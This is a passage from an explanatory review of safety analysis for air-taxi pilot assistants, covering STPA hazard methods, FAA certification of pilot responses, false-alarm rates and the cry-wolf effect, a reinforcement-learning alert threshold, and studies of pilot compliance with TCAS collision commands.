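Code that matches the architecture perfectly can still be unsafe. Sun and Fleming (2022), in *A new safety-guided design methodology to complement model-based safety analysis*, point out that a design can pass verification and still be dangerous because the model omits a scenario or the property being checked does not capture the hazard. They quote Nancy Leveson of MIT, who wrote that formal verification "can only show consistency between two formal models". In the sensor case, for example, two sensors that are wrong together still satisfy the property.

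Leveson's own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for such omissions. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. Older methods such as fault trees start from an accident and work back through the component failures that could cause it. Sun and Fleming object that the fault trees used in aircraft certification leave out people and software.

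The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, and what feedback each controller receives. For every command in the diagram, they ask when it would be unsafe. Applied to the command to change the position sensor, the standard questions might give these answers:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
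|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | GPS is wrong and the aircraft keeps using it |
| Someone gives it when they should not | GPS is right and the aircraft changes to a faulty lidar |
| It comes too early or too late | The aircraft changes to lidar only after drifting toward a building |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The aircraft keeps using lidar after flying into fog |

Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe command might have seemed reasonable at the time. With the faulty lidar, the assistant may treat agreement between sensors as a sign of accuracy, and the pilot may have no view of the ground to compare with the display. These causes suggest remedies, such as an independent position check, that analysts would not find by proving properties of the switching rule.

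Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, tried System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on an automated crew member that lowers the landing gear. If the gear was not down before touchdown, the aircraft could crash, or only have to go around if the pilots had noticed. The severity of a fault in the assistant can therefore depend on what the pilots know.

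They also warn that STPA is largely manual and that its quality depends on the analyst's skill and knowledge. They were unsure it would be enough by itself for a new kind of aircraft with no operating history. STPA also does not replace the older methods. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison on a collision-avoidance system in which STPA found more software hazards and a conventional failure analysis found more component failures.

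### Commands that are unsafe together

In standard STPA, analysts examine one command at a time, but a pilot and an assistant can each act sensibly and together create a hazard. After an aborted landing, the pilot might climb to the left to avoid a crane while the assistant turns right toward the next pad. Or neither might choose a pad, because each expects the other to do it.

Leveson's group at MIT extended the method to cover this, in a version called STPA-Teaming. As Neogi and colleagues describe it, the extension adds the group's nine patterns of shared control to the diagram. Analysts then search for unsafe combinations of commands, especially gaps, overlaps and mismatches in authority, and transfers that go wrong.

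Ten commands that a controller can either give or withhold make 1,024 combinations, and twenty make more than a million. The MIT method therefore starts with broad groups of combinations, discards those that do not matter and examines the rest in detail. The researchers have used it on missions that a human pilot shares with uncrewed aircraft, and it can reveal causes that analysts had not considered systematically. Analysts still rely partly on rules of thumb to trace a dangerous combination back to its causes.

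### Timing and hidden assumptions

Sun and Fleming developed their extension, STPA+, in the Iowa State part of the same NASA programme. It is meant to find dangerous scenarios while engineers are still writing the model, so that the later proof covers them.

One of its three methods deals with timing. Safety rules often limit how an aircraft may carry out a manoeuvre, such as how close it may come to the ground, without specifying when the manoeuvre must start or stop. STPA+ adds a period in which an action must start to avoid a hazard and periods in which it must not start. In Sun and Fleming's example, a car must merge before its lane ends but must not merge without a gap in the traffic. If no gap appears in time, the car has no safe choice, and its controller needs a plan for that. An air taxi over a blocked pad could face the same problem if other traffic closed the route to the next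 pad until the taxi's battery was too low to get there.

Another method attaches an assumption to every limit. Sun and Fleming describe an eVTOL that has to descend to a pad at a constant angle. In an example with invented figures, the aircraft can hold any angle from 6 to 12 degrees if its battery is well charged and the crosswind is light. The landing site requires more than 8 degrees in normal operation, to keep aircraft clear of a neighbouring pad. Today's payload limits the aircraft to 10 degrees. The pilot or the assistant can therefore choose an angle between 8 and 10 degrees.

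In an emergency, the site opens a backup pad, and arriving aircraft need an angle of more than 11 degrees, so no angle satisfies every limit. A proof based on the normal figures would still be valid but would not apply to the flight. Because STPA+ records "normal operation" beside the 8-degree limit, an engineer can see in advance that the limit might change and decide what the assistant should do if it does.

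The third method is a template for the controller itself, which can be a person, software or both. It lists what can go wrong with a decision even when nothing has broken: there may be no safe option, a safe decision may become unsafe, or the decision may come too late. Other methods cover component failures and mistakes in the control calculations.

### Hazards outside the cockpit

Elizebeth and colleagues applied ordinary STPA to a whole eVTOL service, using flights between London Heliport and Silverstone as their example. They worked with Britain's aviation regulator, air traffic controllers, operators, manufacturers and helicopter pilots.

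The researchers found 317 unsafe control actions and analysed the 110 with the highest priority. They identified 377 possible causes of these 110 actions and proposed 432 requirements to address them. After removing duplicates and ranking the rest, they were left with 124 high-priority requirements. Existing regulations, policies and procedures did not cover 56 of these, and 27 of these gaps also affect today's helicopters.

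In one scenario, an air traffic controller clears an eVTOL to continue when neither the controller nor the eVTOL's pilot knows that another aircraft has left its planned route. A perfect agreement between pilot and assistant would not remove this danger, because neither has the information. The researchers propose a system that alerts controllers when an aircraft's position, altitude or speed is not as expected.

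The study cannot show how to divide authority inside the cockpit, because it assumed one pilot on board and no autonomous flight, and did not examine the aircraft's design. The priorities are also partly a matter of opinion, because experts gave quite different scores to the same unsafe action, and sometimes only one person reviewed the results for an organisation. Some requirements have blanks where a time limit should be, such as a self-check "every x sec". Hazard analysis can show that a response needs a time limit, but someone still has to work out the limit.

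### What certification asks about pilot responses

The FAA certifies powered-lift aircraft as a "special class". The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for Archer's air taxi explains that the agency selects suitable requirements from its existing rules, including those for airplanes and helicopters, and adds others where needed. In July 2025, the FAA issued *Type Certification* (2025), guidance with criteria that makers of certain powered-lift aircraft can use, although they may propose other ways to comply.

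Guidance for large airplanes covers pilot responses in more detail. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) carries out an instruction from Congress, in a 2020 law on aircraft certification, to emphasise clear documentation of failures and of how long pilots take to respond to them. If a manufacturer's safety analysis depends on the crew doing something, the manufacturer should verify that:

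- the system really gives the indication, in every relevant phase of flight and set of conditions
- the crew will recognise it
- it is reasonable to expect the crew to complete the action successfully and in time

Manufacturers should consult pilots and human-factors specialists about this, and complex cases may need simulator or flight tests. If the crew might not respond in time, the manufacturer must consider the consequences and identify which tasks or systems to change. The guidance is voluntary, so manufacturers can show compliance in another way.

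The FAA sets numerical targets for equipment failures, and a catastrophic one should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. But it says that calculating such probabilities for crew errors is "not currently considered feasible". Instead, the analysis may count the crew's action as done if the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive. This is much like the pilot's contract in AGREE, because the analysis then assumes that the crew responds every time.

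Treating the pilot as a safeguard requires evidence. Neogi and colleagues write that a pilot may not be a valid safeguard if there is too little time to respond, if the pilot cannot keep track of the situation, or if the necessary skills have faded. But when they wrote in May 2025, the industry had no well-established common method for validating assumptions about crew responses. Manufacturers used their own processes, and a committee of the standards body SAE was drafting reports on the subject in response to the 737 MAX accidents.

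The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade group, has supplied some of what was missing. After the accidents, GAMA (2023) reviewed the official recommendations and made 15 of its own, with pilot response time among the topics. GAMA's Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group has since published a method for predicting crew errors (December 2024) and one for choosing representative pilots for certification tests (December 2025). The choice of pilots can change the result, because a test pilot who expects a sensor fault will probably respond to the warning sooner than an air taxi pilot on the tenth flight of the day.

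The proofs help establish whether the system gives the air taxi's sensor warning, which is the first of the FAA's three checks. A manufacturer would still need to test whether pilots recognise the warning and respond in time, using a simulated busy approach with other alerts sounding.

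## Deciding when to alert the pilot

The assistant warns the pilot about a position sensor when its reading differs from the other sensors' readings by more than a set limit. Healthy sensors never agree exactly, and sometimes they differ by more than usual. With a low limit, the assistant therefore raises false alarms, though it catches nearly every real fault. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but causes the assistant to miss more faults.

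### The cost of a missed fault

*GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested how pilots respond to false GPS data without an alert. Thirty student pilots flew a simulated Cessna while the researchers falsified the course, distance and speed on some of its displays, as an attacker broadcasting fake GPS signals might. The students took 47 seconds on average to respond, with beginners averaging 52 seconds and the most qualified group 42. An air taxi flying at 60 knots covers about 1.4 kilometres in 47 seconds.

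The students also misread the problem, as all of them seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. Professional pilots might do better, and an air traffic controller, whom the experiment left out, might notice an aircraft off course. But the simulator's map also helped the students by continuing to show the true position. An alert identifying GPS as the problem would probably have saved much of the 47 seconds.

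### Why most alerts can be false

Faults are rare, so false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks. The assistant detects 99% of faults, and raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. The share of alerts that are true is

*pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of checks with a fault, *d* is the share of faults detected, and *f* is the share of fault-free checks that raise a false alarm. In this case,

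0.001 × 0.99 ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09,

so only about 9% of alerts are true. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises this to about 50%. Over 100,000 checks, the numbers look like this:

| | 1% false alarms | 0.1%, with better sensors | 0.1%, with a higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 99 | 99 | 94 |
| Faults missed | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 | 100 |
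| Alerts that are true | 9% | 50% | 48% |

The last column shows the results of keeping the original sensors and raising the limit, assuming that the differences between readings follow bell curves of equal width with and without a fault. The higher limit results in about 900 fewer false alarms but five more missed faults.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, note that even a system with a high detection rate and few false alarms can give mostly false alerts if real faults are rare enough. At the original settings, if one check in 10,000 involved a real fault, only 1% of alerts would be true. An alert about a more reliable sensor is therefore less likely to be true.

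How often the pilot gets a false alarm depends on both the false alarm rate and how often the assistant checks. If the assistant checked once a second and each check were independent, a 1% rate would produce a false alarm about every 100 seconds.

An alert that is true only 9% of the time is still useful, because a fault is 90 times as likely after the alert as before it. Responding makes sense if ignoring a real fault would be more than about ten times as bad as responding to a false alert. That is almost certainly true if the response is to glance at the map while flying among tall buildings, but it may not be if the response is to abort a landing with a low battery.

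### How false alarms affect later responses

People who get many false alarms tend to respond to the next alert more slowly or ignore it, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, Cafarelli and Hansman (1998) had US Air Force pilots fly an F-16 simulator with a missile warning system set to three false alarm rates. As the rate rose, the pilots trusted the system less, took longer to react and were hit by more missiles. Even pilots who had little trust in the system preferred to keep some of the automation rather than turn it off.

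Manzey and colleagues studied how people's responses to alarms depend on the share of alarms that are true. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group. The students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. After practice, the 10% group responded to about 16% of alarms, while the 70% and 90% groups responded to nearly all of them. Of the 35 students in the 10%, 30% and 50% groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms.

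Ignoring the alarms made sense in that experiment because students lost as many points for a needless response as for a missed fault, and ignoring alarms left more time for their other task. A pilot has far more to lose from a missed fault, so the percentages may not carry over to a cockpit. In an older experiment by Getty and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, people still responded quickly when 39% of warnings were true but slowed down at 25%.

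In a second experiment, participants could check each alarm against other data, and they ignored far fewer alarms. They still ignored far fewer when checking took more effort, although adding another task affected how they responded. An air taxi display that shows all three sensor positions gives the pilot a similar way to check alarms, but a busy pilot may have no time to use it.

A system that rarely misses a fault lets the pilot safely monitor less closely while it is silent, even if it gives more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe tested this in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* with two groups of 12 student pilots. The pilots kept a moving cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a traffic display with an imperfect collision alert. One group's alert produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms, while the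 other's produced four false alarms for every miss.

The second group was about a second slower in some conditions, but it was much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic. It also kept the cursor steadier, probably because the pilots spent less time checking the traffic themselves. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the gain in accuracy. About 70% of the second group's alerts were true, which was possible only because roughly half the aircraft on the display were on a collision course. The researchers caution against extending the result to systems where dangers are rare and most alerts are false. Their experiment supports accepting some extra false alarms, but it offers little support for a system in which 91% of alerts are false.

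Airline crews already receive false alerts. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* describes how GPS interference near war zones can set off an airliner's "pull up" ground proximity warning when the aircraft is at a safe height. A workgroup whose findings appear on the website of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, called the number of false alerts "astounding" and warned of an "increasing normalization of risk".

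In GPS Daily's *False GPS signal surge makes life hard for pilots*, a European airline manager explains that crews have to fly the emergency manoeuvre the first time the alarm sounds, even if they can see it is false. If it sounds again and their analysis has found no danger, their only option is to turn it off. Other systems stay on, but the crew loses one of its protections against flying into the ground.

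### An assistant that learns when to warn

Pilots differ in how large an error they want to hear about, so Ganeriwala and colleagues' assistant learns part of its alert limit from the pilot. It never warns in the normal range and always warns in the Safety range, so it learns only at levels 1 and 2, separately for each sensor. The assistant becomes more likely to warn about similar errors if the pilot agrees with an alert, and less likely if the pilot disagrees.

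The assistant uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software keeps a score for each possible action and adjusts it after a reward or penalty. In each training trial, the researchers introduced a random sensor error, and the assistant either warned the pilot or stayed silent. It received +1 if its choice matched the pilot's preference and −1 if it did not. The "pilot" was a script, so the training shows that the software can learn a consistent preference, but not how real pilots would answer.

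Early in training, the scores mean little. If the assistant always chose the action with the higher score, one lucky reward could settle the matter before it had properly tried the other. It therefore explores, which means that it sometimes chooses the action with the lower score. In one of the methods the team tried, called Boltzmann selection, the chance of warning is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*W* − *S*)/*T*)),

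where *W* is the score for warning, *S* is the score for silence, and *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose *W* is 0.5 and *S* is −0.5. At a temperature of 5, the assistant warns 55% of the time, so it is close to tossing a coin. At 0.25, it warns 98% of the time.

The team tried high temperatures, low temperatures and simulated annealing, which starts with a high temperature and gradually lowers it. Lowering it too fast can leave the assistant with a poor choice, while lowering it too slowly prolongs training. The assistant should explore only in a simulator, because exploring in flight would mean sometimes withholding an alert at random.

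The display shows the pilot what the assistant has learned. A bar beside the map represents the size of the error. Its middle sections are red for error sizes the assistant will warn about and green for those it will not. The scores appear above the bars. A second description in the paper gives a different colour scheme, with white for level 1 alerts and red for level 2.

Showing the pilot which errors the assistant will not report is a good idea, but the colours could mislead. Pilots normally take green to mean that all is well. On this bar, a green section at level 2 means that the assistant will not report a fairly large error. A label such as "no alert" would be clearer, and probably more useful in flight than a score of −1.00.

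### Preferences that contradict each other

The paper is inconsistent about what the assistant was supposed to learn. A table lists the pilot's preferences for each sensor, but the text describes a scripted pilot who expected a warning whenever the error reached level 2 or above. If that rule applied to all three sensors, and the script wanted no warning below level 2, the two compare as follows:

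| Sensor | Error range | Preference in the table | Preference in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Level 1 | Warn | Do not warn |
| GPS | Level 2 | Do not warn | Warn |
| Lidar | Level 1 | Warn | Do not warn |
| Lidar | Level 2 | Warn | Warn |
| Inertial unit | Level 1 | Do not warn | Do not warn |
| Inertial unit | Level 2 | Do not warn | Warn |

They agree in only two of the six cases. The table's GPS preferences are also odd, because few pilots would want an alert for a small error but not for a larger one. Someone may have swapped the two entries, but that would not explain the differences for lidar and the inertial unit.

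The example scores add to the confusion. Ganeriwala and colleagues score warning about low errors in the inertial unit at 0.95, and warning about low errors in lidar at −1.00. If "low" means level 1, both scores are the opposite of what the table shows. The paper concludes that the assistant learned the pilot's preferences, but a reader cannot check this without knowing which preferences it was supposed to learn.

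### Fifty trials and when to stop

Neogi and colleagues report that knowing when to stop training was one of the main difficulties. They ran 50 trials and tracked the scores, which settled after about 35 trials near +1.70 for giving an alert and −1.60 for withholding one. Both scores are further from zero than a single reward of +1 or −1, so they cannot be simple averages of those rewards. Neogi and colleagues mention that each selection method changed the size of the reward, which may explain the difference.

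A steady score shows that further trials were changing little, but the assistant could still have settled on a poor alert limit. Neogi and colleagues call the decision to stop training "more an art than a science". The result was also sensitive to the starting values, and different rules of thumb for training could produce different alert limits.

An assistant that learns when to alert its pilot would be hard to certify. Two air taxis of the same type could respond differently to the same GPS error because their assistants started from different values. If learning continued in service, one aircraft might warn about an error on Monday and ignore the same error on Friday. A manufacturer would have trouble meeting the rule that cockpit equipment must behave predictably. It could stop the learning before delivery and test the fixed result, but the assistant could then no longer adapt to its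 pilot.

### Separate limits for each sensor and phase of flight

The assistant gave fewer false alarms when it could learn different preferences for different types of error and phases of flight. Neogi and colleagues call the reduction significant but give no figures. "False alarm" seems to mean an alert that the scripted pilot did not want, even if the sensor really was wrong.

The likely reason is that a single limit has to be a compromise. Suppose a pilot wants alerts for position errors above 40 metres in cruise and above 10 metres on the approach. A 10-metre limit everywhere would produce unwanted alerts in cruise, while a 40-metre limit everywhere would miss errors that matter near the pad. Separate limits for each phase avoid both problems. Sensors need separate limits for the same reason. If a pilot keeps rejecting alerts about small drifts in the inertial unit, the assistant should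 not also reduce its GPS alerts.

The drawback is that each preference needs its own examples. Three sensors, two middle ranges and three phases of flight make 18 preferences. If the assistant needed 35 examples to learn each one, it would need 630 in total. A simulator can supply those quickly, but a pilot whose sensors usually work might not see that many alerts in years of flying.

### When the pilot teaches the assistant to stay silent

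A pilot's answer to an alert doesn't reliably show whether the alert was right. Suppose GPS has a real error at level 2, and a busy pilot presses "disagree" to clear the message. In this invented example, the assistant's score for warning starts at 0.6 and its score for silence at 0. Each answer moves the warning score a fifth of the way toward +1 for "agree" or −1 for "disagree". Three rejections lower the warning score to 0.28, then 0.02, then −0.18. Silence then has the higher score, so the assistant stops warning about that kind of error.

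Once the assistant stops alerting the pilot to errors of a certain size, it may never start again. During training, the script also scored silence, so the assistant lost a point whenever it failed to give a needed warning. A real pilot can only accept or reject the alerts that the assistant gives. Without exploration, the assistant would get no further responses about errors of that size, and the scores would not change even if the pilot would now welcome the warning.

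The fixed Safety range limits the harm, because no number of rejections can turn off its alerts. The protection depends on where the range begins. Suppose level 2 covers errors from 20 to 50 metres and Safety starts at 50. An error that grows by 5 metres a second takes six seconds to cross level 2, so the warning comes six seconds late. An error that stays at 45 metres never causes an alert, even during a landing. Designers should therefore start the Safety range at the largest error that is safe for the pilot not to know about, which will be smaller on the approach than in cruise.

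Withholding an alert may also do more than leave the pilot unwarned. Neogi and colleagues write that the learned preferences are used in deciding when to disable a faulty sensor. The five-second switch presumably also needs an alert to start its countdown.

Even careful pilots may teach the assistant to alert at the wrong times. Meyer and Sheridan (2017) argue in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that users often cannot find the best setting, partly because they react strongly to false alarms and partly because the information they need is hard to collect. For example, a pilot remembers annoying alerts but may never learn that a higher threshold would have made the assistant miss a fault.

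Experiments outside aviation support this. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, had 47 people correct texts with a simulated spell-checker at two alert settings. The better setting depended on both the person's ability and the difficulty of the text. On easier passages, for example, the more sensitive setting cut the errors of higher-ability users by 30%. But participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting that worked better for them. In an earlier study that Gadala and colleagues cite, users moved the alert threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

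These results support fitting the limit to the pilot, but not basing it only on what the pilot likes. A safer design could base the reward on whether the sensor was wrong, which engineers can often work out from recorded data after landing. It should also keep each pilot's settings separate, since an air taxi will have several pilots and the system should not withhold alerts from one because it learned to withhold them from another.

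### Wording, timing and explanation

The students in the GPS experiment knew that something was wrong before they knew what it was, so an alert should name the faulty sensor. With only "Navigation fault", the pilot has to search the display for the fault, its size and an alternative, all of which are included in "GPS off by one block, lidar available".

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a paper about air traffic control, warns that if an alert is often false and sounds like other alerts, controllers may start to disregard the others too. In an air taxi, a warning about a possible sensor fault should therefore sound different from a warning about a building ahead.

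Spoken alerts have advantages over visual ones, but they also interrupt the pilot. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, pilots detected conflicts much more accurately with a voice alert than with a coloured border, and controlled the cursor equally well. In the second, which had more false alarms, the voice gave only a slight advantage and seemed to make the flying a little worse. It would make sense to use a voice for errors in the Safety range and a visual message for most smaller ones.

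Adding a middle level of alert may not help. Wickens and Colcombe tested an alert with an extra "maybe" level and found no general benefit. In their second experiment, the extra level slowed pilots down when the alert was visual and the flying task was difficult. Some earlier studies had found an advantage, so the question is open, but designers should test a display with several levels of severity before assuming that more detail is better.

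Waiting briefly before alerting the pilot can make alerts more reliable. If the assistant in the first example warned only after two checks in a row had found a fault, it would detect 98% of faults, and about 91% of its alerts would be true instead of 9%. These figures assume that errors in the two checks are independent. Real errors often last longer than one check, so the gain would be smaller. With one check a second, an aircraft flying at 60 knots travels about 30 metres during the wait. That delay is usually acceptable in cruise but may not be just before landing.

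*Human-Computer Interaction and Human-AI Collaboration in Advanced Air Mobility* (Yamac Sagirli, Zhao and Wang, 2024) recommends that highly automated systems explain their decisions to the pilots who supervise them. Explanations may affect trust, but the more immediate problem is that they take time to read. For a sensor warning, the map with its three position markers can provide most of the explanation. The assistant can keep the figures and the history of the fault on a second page for when the pilot has time.

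## Do pilots accept and follow automated alerts?

Researchers who report that pilots "accept" an automated system may have measured any of four things. For the air taxi's warning that GPS is unreliable, and its offer of lidar instead, the four would be:

- stated attitude: what pilots say about the assistant, such as how much they trust it on a five-point scale
- agreement: how often they press "agree" when they are free to refuse
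- compliance: whether they do what a warning demands, correctly and in time, when a rule obliges them to
- appropriate reliance: whether they follow the assistant when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong

Appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, is more closely linked to safety than attitude, agreement or compliance. A pilot who dislikes the assistant may still obey every warning, and one who trusts it completely will press "agree" even when lidar and the inertial unit are both wrong. Appropriate reliance is also the hardest of the four to measure, because researchers have to know whether each piece of advice was right. In the icing experiment, they could compare pilots' responses to correct and incorrect displays, but most studies of pilots measure attitude, agreement or compliance instead.

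### What people say about flying with automation

Kranich and colleagues (2026) surveyed 125 respondents about single-pilot airliners. Average acceptance was 1.59 out of 5, and 80.8% of respondents rejected reduced crews. Acceptance rose with trust, but the correlation was only 0.32, which means that trust is associated with about a tenth of the variation in acceptance. A campaign to build trust in the technology might therefore change few minds.

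These answers carry over poorly to air taxis. Airline pilots would lose a colleague in a move to single-pilot airliners, and perhaps their jobs as well. An air taxi has no second pilot to remove, so its pilot would compare the assistant with having no help.

Pilots' answers also depend on whether they are asked about delegating tasks or choosing a co-pilot. Pilots who tried the Playbook interface were willing to give tasks to an automated co-pilot but still preferred a human one.

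### Agreement and seeing the reason

Pilots agree with an alert more readily when what they see on their own display fits the logic behind it. In *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, a simulator study of collision alerts during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, Pritchett and Hansman (1997) found that this match, called consonance, significantly improved agreement.

The air taxi's display is only partly consonant in this sense. It shows the three sensor positions on a map, but the limit that triggers a warning changes with height. The same gap between markers may therefore trigger a warning on the approach but not in cruise. Drawing the current limit as a ring around each marker would show why the warnings differ.

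The display would also make a wrong warning more convincing. If lidar and the inertial unit are wrong in the same way, the pilot sees two markers close together inside a ring and GPS far outside it, just as in a real GPS fault. The display and the alert use the same readings, so the pilot could discover the error only from outside evidence, such as a landmark below.

Explanations may matter just as much when software rejects a command. In a Georgia Tech study of a surveillance task, participants disliked an autopilot that rejected their inputs without explanation. The participants were not pilots and the finding concerns their attitudes, so it does not show how a trained pilot would respond. But an air taxi's computer treats every movement of the stick as a request, and a pilot will want to know why a request had no effect.

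### Commands that pilots have to obey

The best evidence on compliance comes from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a device on airliners that tracks nearby aircraft by their transponders. If one comes too close, TCAS first calls "Traffic, traffic" so that the pilots can look for it. If a collision still seems possible, it issues a command to climb, descend, level off or limit the vertical speed. This command is formally called a resolution advisory, but pilots have little choice about obeying it.

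According to IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), pilots should start to respond to a collision avoidance command within five seconds, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else. They may refuse only if obeying would endanger the aircraft, and stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take priority. Seeing another aircraft out of the window does not justify ignoring the command, because that aircraft may not be the one that triggered it.

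The international pilots' association, IFALPA, has stated strong support for this rule. FlightGlobal reports its view that pilots should always follow a command and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examines whether pilots follow TCAS commands. When TCAS issues a command, the aircraft's transponder can send the details to a radar station on the ground. Michalski and Drozdowski, who work for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, collected these messages over 12 months from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They kept the 1,176 first commands that lasted at least eight seconds and graded just over 1,000 of them. They did not grade the rest because the messages left out the speed limit that the pilot had to observe.

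Such commands are rare. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an earlier article on the same data, put the rate at one every 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every nine years, so few pilots have much practice with them outside a simulator.

The first results were poor. Eight seconds after each command, pilots had responded correctly in 38% of cases and too weakly in 24%. They had exceeded the required vertical speed in 4% and seemed to be flying the opposite way in 34%.

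### Did a third of pilots fly the wrong way?

Pilots probably do not accept and follow automated alerts. However, of the 348 responses counted as opposite, 315 were to commands to level off, and the grading method graded those responses harshly.

Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS commands it to level off. That is close to the average vertical speed the researchers found in such cases. A pilot who responds exactly as the international standard expects takes five seconds to react, then changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. After eight seconds the aircraft is still climbing at

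2,100 − (3 × 483) ≈ 650 feet per minute.

The strict method, which the report calls Method A, compares the aircraft's vertical speed at that moment with the required speed. The aircraft is climbing when it should be level, so the response can count as opposite even though the pilot has done everything right so far.

After receiving comments on the first edition, EUROCONTROL added an adjusted method, Method B. It allows the pilot five seconds to react, limits how quickly the aircraft is expected to change its vertical speed, and adds a tolerance of 300 feet per minute. Under this method, the pilot in the example passes with any climb rate below about 950 feet per minute. A response counts as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction since the command.

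The two methods give very different results for the same recordings:

| Response | Strict, 8 s | Strict, 12 s | Adjusted, 8 s | Adjusted, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| None | Not separate | Not separate | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

Under the strict method, compliance rises from 38% to 55% between eight and 12 seconds. Most of the increase probably comes from pilots finishing manoeuvres they had already begun, since the adjusted method counts those manoeuvres as compliance at eight seconds and shows no improvement afterwards. The 12-second figures also exclude commands that ended before then, so they cover a slightly different set of flights.

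Michalski and Drozdowski think the strict method may over-count opposite responses, but they want to check this against recordings from the aircraft. Radar data reach the controllers' system only every four seconds, and the software that smooths them can miscalculate vertical speed. IATA, the airlines' trade association, now recommends that airlines use the adjusted method. On present evidence, the better summary is that pilots followed 55% of the alerts and did the opposite in 1% of cases.

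### The commands that pilots followed least

Compliance with commands to climb or descend was still low under the adjusted method. After eight seconds, pilots were following 30% of the climbs and 34% of the descents, compared with more than 60% of the commands to level off. Nearly a quarter of commands to climb or descend had produced no measurable response. The response rate was lowest for aircraft in level flight, with no response to 24 of 38 such commands.

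Pilots can have an understandable reason to respond late to a level-off command. TCAS does not take into account that an aircraft is about to stop climbing at its assigned altitude, so it may issue a command when two aircraft are due to pass safely 1,000 feet apart. Many people in the industry believe that pilots, knowing they are about to level off, often wait until they reach the assigned altitude. Waiting still breaks the rule, and it leaves no margin if the pilots have misheard the altitude. This reason rarely applies to a command to climb or descend.

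The radar data suggest that following these commands helps. In close encounters, seven aircraft whose pilots followed a command to climb or descend passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of about 460 feet. For 26 aircraft that did not respond to a command, the average was about 280 feet and the smallest gap was 24 feet. The samples are small, and the other aircraft may have manoeuvred too, so the figures do not measure how much safety the commands add.

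The study has little data from the heights at which air taxis will fly, since only 27 of the graded commands came below about 3,000 feet. It also covers mostly airliners with two pilots, one of whom can watch the instruments while the other flies. Airline crews complied better than the crews of business, cargo and military aircraft, which suggests that compliance differs between types of operation, but these results can't be used to estimate compliance among air taxi pilots.

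Recent figures are hard to get because airlines seldom publish their flight-recorder data. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, an online summary last edited in March 2025, still gives the EUROCONTROL results. IATA planned to add measures based on the adjusted method to its shared flight-data dashboard in 2025, which should eventually provide a larger sample.

### Why a survey found only 11%

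Pilots' own accounts suggest much better compliance. Blajev and Drozdowski's *TCAS RA not followed* presents a 2016 survey of 3,800 pilots. About 37% had received a command to avoid a collision in the previous five years, and 15% of those reported not following one. The researchers estimated that pilots fail to follow about 11% of commands.

The survey also asked those pilots what they had done instead. Applying their answers to the 11% allows a rough comparison with the radar study:

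| Response | Survey, share of all commands | Radar, adjusted method at 8 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9% |
| Too weak | 4% | 31% |
| Excessive | 1% | 4% |
| Opposite | 1% | 1% |
| Total not followed correctly | 11% | 45% |

Most of the gap comes from weak responses. A pilot who heard "Climb, climb" and climbed too slowly probably remembers obeying, but the radar study counts that response as a failure. The survey therefore comes closer to measuring how often pilots knowingly disobey, while the radar study comes closer to measuring how well they fly the manoeuvre. Faulty memory and embarrassment may explain some of the rest.

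The radar study excluded commands shorter than eight seconds, but 15% of the pilots who had not followed a command said this was because it was brief. Including the short commands would probably have widened the gap.

By far the most common reason for not complying, given by 45%, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft or was avoiding it by eye. Another 11% were close to the ground. Distrust was a minor cause, with only 5% not trusting TCAS. Pilots mostly thought they had better information than the system. This will sometimes be true, but they may also have been looking at the wrong aircraft.

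That is a problem for air taxis, which will often fly low and in good visibility. Of the commands that pilots reported not following or not following precisely, 46% came below 3,000 feet, compared with 14% of those they followed. The radar study found no such pattern, but it included only 27 commands at those heights, so it was unlikely to detect one.

### Letting the autopilot obey

If pilots respond late or weakly, the autopilot could fly the manoeuvre instead. Amy Pritchett and her colleagues at Georgia Tech tested this.

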